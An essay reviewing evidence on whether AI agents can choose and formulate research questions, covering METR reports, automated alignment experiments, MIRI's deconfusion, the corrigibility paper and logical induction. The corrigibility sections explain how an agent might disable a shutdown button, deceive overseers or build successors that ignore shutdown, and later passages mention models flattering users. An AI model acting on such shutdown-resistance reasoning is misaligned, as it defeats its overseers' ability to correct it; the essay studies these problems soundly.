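METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best independent evidence on who directs research at a leading laboratory, but outsiders can't check most of it. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's findings support the laboratories' statements that people are in charge, but they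 don't show how well the models would choose research questions if people let them.

Self-reports can mislead in either direction. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's models improved only about twice as fast. The two figures measure different things, since researchers can finish more work without the laboratory's models improving at the same rate. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing. But according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the company's public risk report in August understated the acceleration.

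A randomised experiment avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had the same task, which made the comparison fair but left participants no choice of question.

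### Agents with a target and a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents more freedom over how to reach a goal. The researchers chose ten alignment failures, ways a model can behave badly, such as agreeing with a user's false belief or making claims that a source doesn't support. For each failure, they chose a small model to repair and three to five benchmarks to measure success.

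Five agents, all using Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and spent about 30 minutes training the small model. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again, for up to 48 hours. On each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

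fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 40%, 40% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 20%, the cube root of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero. Choosing this formula therefore meant deciding in advance that a repair had to work well on every benchmark to count as good.

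The agents' best methods improved on the untrained model for all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents never saw. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

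Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct contest between people and agents. The people had one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Taking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. The agents also had help from people, because they read published research.

In another experiment, 30 runs started from a human idea and 30 let the agents choose their own starting point. The two groups performed about equally well, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner conclude that current agents may not need research guidance from experienced people. But the human ideas were methods for repairing a failure that somebody else had selected, and the agents could abandon them after a fair try. The experiment is good evidence that agents can choose an approach when they have a score to guide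 them, but it doesn't test whether they would have picked the right ten failures to work on.

The agents also tried a narrow range of methods. In work on models' habit of agreeing with users, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own better answers, which is close to an approach already prominent in the literature. But an AI judge rated the winning method slightly more novel than the human ideas (39 against 36), so they weren't obviously more original.

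This kind of research requires somebody to have noticed a failure and built a test for it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner list unknown and rare failures as a weakness of their approach, because the agents would have no score to improve. They suggest training a model on earlier generations of AI to predict which new failures the next generation will have, which would automate some of the work of noticing failures. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry about parts of alignment research that people can't easily supervise, such as conceptual problems. Automated work on these could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents detect.

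### Agents with a question and no score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent without giving it a score to optimize. They obtained the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers gave the agent's papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

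The agents did all the engineering without human help. They also understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the original authors had taken. They did worse at deciding what evidence would answer the questions. They tested their hypotheses on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets, found no effect, and reported this as a substantive finding. Tests on so little data may miss a real effect, so the results were only weak evidence that there was none.

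They were also poor at revising the plan. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviewers identified many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the study. The agents that noticed altered biological data but kept their original answer had a similar weakness.

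These are failures of framing, because the agents had a question but didn't turn it into one that their experiments could answer. Other failures were failures of execution, broadly defined. Both agents used less than half of their model budget, stopped with hours remaining, wrote unclearly and ignored the paper's length limit. Some failures were a mixture of the two. An agent that underestimates how much time it has may choose a small dataset when it has time to use a better one.

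Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Both models are older than the strongest ones now available.

Claude Opus 4.8 did the work both here and in the alignment experiment. It beat specialists' ideas when people had defined success, but failed when it had to work out what a successful answer would look like. The comparison isn't controlled, because writing a paper worthy of a top conference is a higher standard than improving a small model, which was the alignment agents' task. The results still fit the idea that an ill-structured problem is harder for a model even after somebody has supplied the question.

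### What people chose for The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026, proposes its own research ideas and tests them. People supplied the 2024 version's starting code, data and objective. The second version needed no code templates, but its developers still chose the field, the criteria for a good idea and where to submit the results. Kirgis and colleagues recount that three of the system's papers went to blind review at a machine-learning workshop in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

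That success is modest evidence about the system's choice of question. Reviewers assess the whole paper, not just the question. Developers can also generate many papers and submit only the most promising, in which case people do some of the selecting. Acceptance is also partly luck. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, and the results suggested that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. Fujimura's runs gave an agent more control over the final choice of question, though a person still wrote the sentence or two that set its research area.

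### When choosing takes most of the time

Faster execution makes it more tempting to delegate the choice of questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher spends 20 hours deciding what to do and 80 hours doing it. If agents make the second part ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours, 71% of which is spent deciding. Even if execution took no time, the project would still take 20 hours, so the researcher would have to decide faster to get more than a fivefold speedup, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

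OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. But METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's models from improving further. Either choosing questions doesn't yet take researchers much time, or the models already help with it more than the published measures show.

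Anthropic expects a future in which people still set the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. A hundred people could not choose every question for that much research. They might still decide which problems the company works on, but they would have to leave most of the smaller questions to the models.

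## Formulation in AI alignment: the case of deconfusion

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some alignment problems come with scores, like the benchmarks on which Claude agents repaired ten known failures, but others have none because researchers have not yet worked out what question they are asking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment, calls work on these unscored problems "deconfusion".

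Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, defined deconfusion as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". One of his examples is infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. These questions would have confused the best mathematicians of 1700 too. By twenty, he was no longer confused, because later mathematicians, such as Georg Cantor, had worked out concepts that he could simply learn, not because he had become a better mathematician than those of 1700.

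Soares gave an example of a concept in alignment that was still confused. Nobody expects a chess program to take over the world, however much computing power it has, because it reasons only about a chessboard. Some dangers seem to arise only when a system "reasons about the real world", but what does that mean? Ancient people reasoned about the real world without knowing that physical equations describe the universe, so it can't require an accurate picture of reality. If it requires a small model of the whole of reality, why does a hunter-gatherer's idea of a forest full of spirits count when a chessboard doesn't? Soares suspected that these questions were themselves confused.

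Deconfusion is almost purely formulation, because the researcher is trying to find out what the question is. Soares wrote that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". It is also hard to tell when such work has succeeded. He acknowledged that evidence of progress came mostly from abstract arguments, with little from practical demonstrations, and that MIRI had needed recruits whose research taste closely matched its own.

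Deconfusion leaves a poor record for a model to learn from. A new insight usually sounds obvious once someone states it, and Soares apologised for how badly his own papers explained what had confused him beforehand. MIRI also decided in 2018 to keep most of its new results private.

### What should a shutdown button do?

Soares's list of confused remarks from the 1990s includes the idea that people could just unplug a dangerous AI. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines why this might not work. The paper defines a corrigible AI as one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though it has an incentive to resist.

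The incentive comes from modelling the AI as an agent that maximises expected utility. Utility is a numerical score for outcomes, and the agent picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average score. If the agent scores well by running normally, being turned off would lower its expected score. It therefore has a reason to disable the button, deceive the people who might press it, or build another agent without a button.

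In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. They want to combine the two so that the agent:

1. shuts down if somebody presses the button
2. has no incentive to prevent this
3. has no incentive to cause it
4. builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too
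5. otherwise maximises U_N.

The obvious method is to use U_N if nobody presses the button, and to give a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the button. The agent can give up one point of normal value to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. The table shows the expected utility of each choice.

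| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |

If the reward for being shut down is low, the agent interferes to stay on. If it is high, the agent tries to get itself turned off, and if it can't reach the button, it might do something harmful so that the programmers press it. A reward of 10 works here, but only until the agent's prospects change. If the agent wins a lottery, normal work becomes worth more than 10 and it again has a reason to resist shutdown.

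Soares and colleagues therefore examined a variation on a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the reward automatically. If somebody presses the button, the agent's utility is U_S + f(a₁), where a₁ is its first action, E is again the expected value, and

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first term adds the value the agent would expect from the normal work it will miss, and the second subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. The agent then expects the same value whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't sacrifice any value from normal work just to change the chance of a press. It also obeys the button, because f depends only on the first action and can't affect which final action is best. Soares and colleagues proved both results.

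The formula fails in two ways. First, suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines. One version obeys shutdown commands and is worth 10 if nobody presses the button and 8 if somebody does. Another version ignores the commands and is slightly quicker to write, so it is worth 10.1 if nobody presses the button and 0 if somebody does. The formula adds 2 to the first version's value after a press and 10.1 to the second's, for totals of 10 and 10.1. The agent therefore picks the second version, and the machines keep running after the agent has shut down. This violates condition 4, and the formula compensates for the outcome however bad it is according to U_S.

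In the other failure, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the formula values this plan at 10. The agent builds the arm, as though arranging to press the button after tails would prevent tails. This violates condition 3.

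These failures also exposed a gap in the question. Making the machines obey shutdown commands takes effort, and conditions 4 and 5 don't specify how much normal work the agent should sacrifice for it. Requiring obedience "at all costs" wouldn't work, because the agent could spend enormous resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down. Soares and colleagues left the problem open and doubted that any simple combination of the two functions would solve it. Even the narrower "switch problem", which assumes a satisfactory U_S, is open according to Arbital's *Utility indifference*.

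### Which parts could a machine have supplied?

A current model could probably have written the proofs in *Corrigibility*, which take a few lines of algebra and are far easier than the math problems that models solved in 2026. The model could also have written down the initial worry, because other researchers had already argued that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist changes to that goal.

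The five conditions and the coin example are harder to assign. A model asked for the requirements of a safe shutdown button would produce a sensible list, but it was trained on this paper and many discussions of it, so its answer is little evidence of whether it could have written the list in 2014. The coin example required someone to doubt a correct result. The theorem shows that the agent won't sacrifice anything to influence the button, and a reader could easily conclude that the agent therefore meets conditions 2 and 3. The agents that ignored altered biological data give little reason for confidence that AI could do this step, though they used older models.

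Somebody also had to judge that the button was worth studying. Soares and colleagues chose it as a small version of the wider problem of correcting an AI, though they did not expect anyone to attach such buttons to real systems. In 2026, researchers were still measuring proposals against the same conditions, which is evidence that the formulation was useful.

It doesn't establish that the formulation was right. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) discusses giving an AI shutdown as its *goal*, which gives up condition 3. Shutdown is easier to define than most goals, and an AI that escaped its developers' control would turn itself off instead of harming people. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent that wants to be shut down might do damage to make people press the button. No theorem shows which formulation is better.

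### Betting on mathematics

The second example began with a fault in probability theory. Under the theory, if one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That is a mathematical truth, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. A perfect reasoner therefore has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, but a person who hasn't calculated the digit can't be that sure. Probability theory therefore gives no guidance on how confident to be about mathematics you haven't had time to work out.

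The problem of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical claims has been known since at least 1950. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) wrote that a major obstacle was that it was "not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". They collected 17 requirements from earlier work. For example, a good reasoner should give a probability of about 10% to a distant digit of π being a 7, and its beliefs should become consistent if it thinks for long enough. Some of the requirements conflict, so no method could meet all 17.

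Garrabrant and colleagues built their answer around just two: a computer must be able to calculate the beliefs, and nobody should be able to exploit them by betting. They made the second requirement precise by imagining a market:

1. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it must buy or sell the share.
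2. Every day, traders look at the prices so far and place orders. They can use any strategy that a computer can calculate efficiently.
3. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes proofs.
4. A trader exploits the market if the plausible value of its holdings has no upper limit over time but its plausible losses do have a limit.

A reasoner meets the criterion if no efficient trader can exploit its prices. Suppose it always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader can buy one share a day and, once the proof appears, make 50 cents on every share. The trader can never lose more than it paid before the proof, but its profits grow without limit, so this reasoner fails the criterion.

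The important choice was to limit the traders to efficient strategies. Earlier arguments for probability theory required that no bookmaker could exploit a rational person. But a bookmaker who knows one mathematical fact that you don't can exploit you, so only someone who knows all of mathematics could meet that requirement. Philosophers had asked for a weaker one since 1967, and limiting the traders provides one that a computer can meet. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) adds that the exact definition of "efficient" is not crucial.

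The criterion turned vague questions about good reasoning into ordinary mathematical ones. You prove that a reasoner has a desirable property by describing a trader who would make money if the reasoner lacked it. For example, a price that kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents would let a trader buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever, so the reasoner's prices must eventually settle. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that ten of the other requirements follow from the criterion.

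Garrabrant and colleagues also had to show that something meets their criterion, and this required restricting which traders to allow. One difficult case is the statement "This statement's price is below 50 cents." If its price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy; otherwise it is false and they should sell. A trader who switches abruptly at 50 cents leaves no stable price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allowed only traders whose orders change continuously with prices. Such a trader cannot go from buying to selling without passing through a price at which it does neither, which makes it possible to calculate prices that no trader can exploit.

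The resulting algorithm is far too slow to use, and many of its guarantees hold only in the long run. Soares valued it because it gave him and his colleagues a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, when a few years earlier they could not write down any such theory.

Models could have done more of this work than of the work in *Corrigibility*. The initial problem and the requirements were already in the literature, and models are good at the reviewing needed to collect them. The proofs are long, but a machine can check them. Choosing the criterion was the creative step, but even there the evidence for the result didn't depend on anyone's taste, because ten requirements proposed for separate reasons all followed from one idea.

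That suggests a training signal for at least some formulation. A developer could give a model a list of requirements and reward it for finding a short criterion from which many of them provably follow. The model would also have to prove that something meets the criterion, because a criterion that nothing can meet implies every requirement. People would still have to supply the list, and the reward would not measure whether the topic deserved the effort. Soares himself wrote that machine-learning researchers had no practical use for logical induction.

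### The case for handing the work to AI

Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, argued in 2022 that evaluating research is easier than generating it. A referee can spend a day reviewing a paper that took a year to write, so people could benefit from alignment research that they couldn't have produced themselves. The coin example fits his argument well, because once someone has thought of the arm, anyone who can calculate an average can confirm that it breaks the formula.

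*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, builds on Leike's idea of an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith thinks people can check some types of research better than others. Sometimes they need only see whether a number improved. In what he calls normal science, they can use experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can only think and argue about it, and he considers humanity's record there much weaker.

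He defines conceptual research by how people check it rather than by the thinking it requires. Einstein's relativity doesn't count, because mathematics and observation could test it. *Logical Induction* counts even though it is full of proofs, because they establish that the algorithm meets the criterion but leave open whether the criterion captures good reasoning.

Carlsmith would automate the experimental parts of alignment first, then use the extra labour to find better ways of checking the conceptual parts. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether an AI assistant helps those people notice. They could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, which would give evidence about whether it remains reliable on problems that people can't check. He is cautiously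 optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't first require major conceptual advances that only argument can assess.

### What a checker can miss

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has objected that people can't successfully outsource a problem they don't understand, because they will ask for the wrong thing and won't be able to tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

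A critic makes a related point in *can we safely automate alignment research*, the online discussion of Carlsmith's essay. The critic looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers and found two conflicting figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Someone who trusted only experiments would repeat both measurements, get the same two figures, and conclude that biology is messy. The critic's explanation was that one experiment wasn't measuring what the experimenters thought it was. If ordinary science depends on such insights, experimental feedback alone may not produce a good automated scientist.

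Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests this explanation, further experiments can test it. The critic then pointed out that if a model names an important idea missing from a paper, you can usually check the suggestion, but if it says the paper looks good, you can't confirm that nothing is missing. Leike's principle is therefore much stronger for judging a proposed criticism than for judging the absence of one. A reviewer could have correctly checked every line of the utility indifference proofs and approved the proposal without noticing the problem of the arm.

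Carlsmith sees this as a general difficulty in getting good suggestions from AI, provided the model isn't deliberately withholding them. A company that wants a better model design also can't tell which ideas its AI failed to mention. Companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem, and alignment researchers could use the solution. The critic largely accepted this argument for ordinary science. The argument is less reassuring for conceptual research, where a company might never find out that its method had failed.

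Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, worries that AI systems will become good at technology before they become good at philosophy, partly because nobody can explain what makes philosophical reasoning correct. The first comment in the same discussion draws a similar contrast between capabilities and alignment research. Developers can ultimately judge capabilities research by revenue or by the output of chips and electricity, and they can try again after a failure. For alignment, they have only fallible human judgement and might not get a second chance. Capabilities research could therefore be inherently easier to automate, however much effort people put into automating alignment.

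Carlsmith mostly agreed, and thinks this is one reason to slow the development of AI capabilities. His essay does offer a partial answer. Philosophers who disagree about the big questions often agree about which arguments are novel or which objections are forceful, and a model could learn those standards. But an argument can meet them and still start from the wrong question, and Carlsmith accepts that even this limited agreement gives grounds for pessimism.

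### When nobody can mark the answer

The judges of research taste described earlier learned from citations, journal decisions and scientists' ratings, which are flawed but plentiful. Alignment is a young field with few experts, who disagree about which of its existing work is good. Carlsmith notes that this makes even "top human expert" hard to define. A model might learn to value deconfusion if trained on the judgements of MIRI's researchers, or to dismiss it if trained on those of their critics, but in neither case would it learn which group was right.

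Later experiments sometimes help. Carlsmith points out that researchers can now test some ideas about deceptive AI that were once purely theoretical. But developers may need to rely on a framing before anyone can test it. The undetected errors that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns of could then enter a safety assessment even if no AI agent sabotaged the work. If every study makes the same mistake about the question, more studies will make the conclusion look stronger without making it more accurate.

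Some of the evidence about how well models do conceptual work is anecdotal. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that leading models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates and he found them helpful for thinking through conceptual questions. The critic with the conflicting measurements reported that models sometimes flattered him and failed to mention a basic confusion in a theory he had shown them. Both were describing models that developers have since replaced.

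A more systematic test would give models several proposals like utility indifference, some with conceptual flaws that specialists had found but not published. Researchers could count the flaws each model missed and the false alarms it raised. They would need new proposals, since any current model may have read about the coin and the arm. They would also have to treat some proposals as sound only because nobody had found a flaw in them yet.
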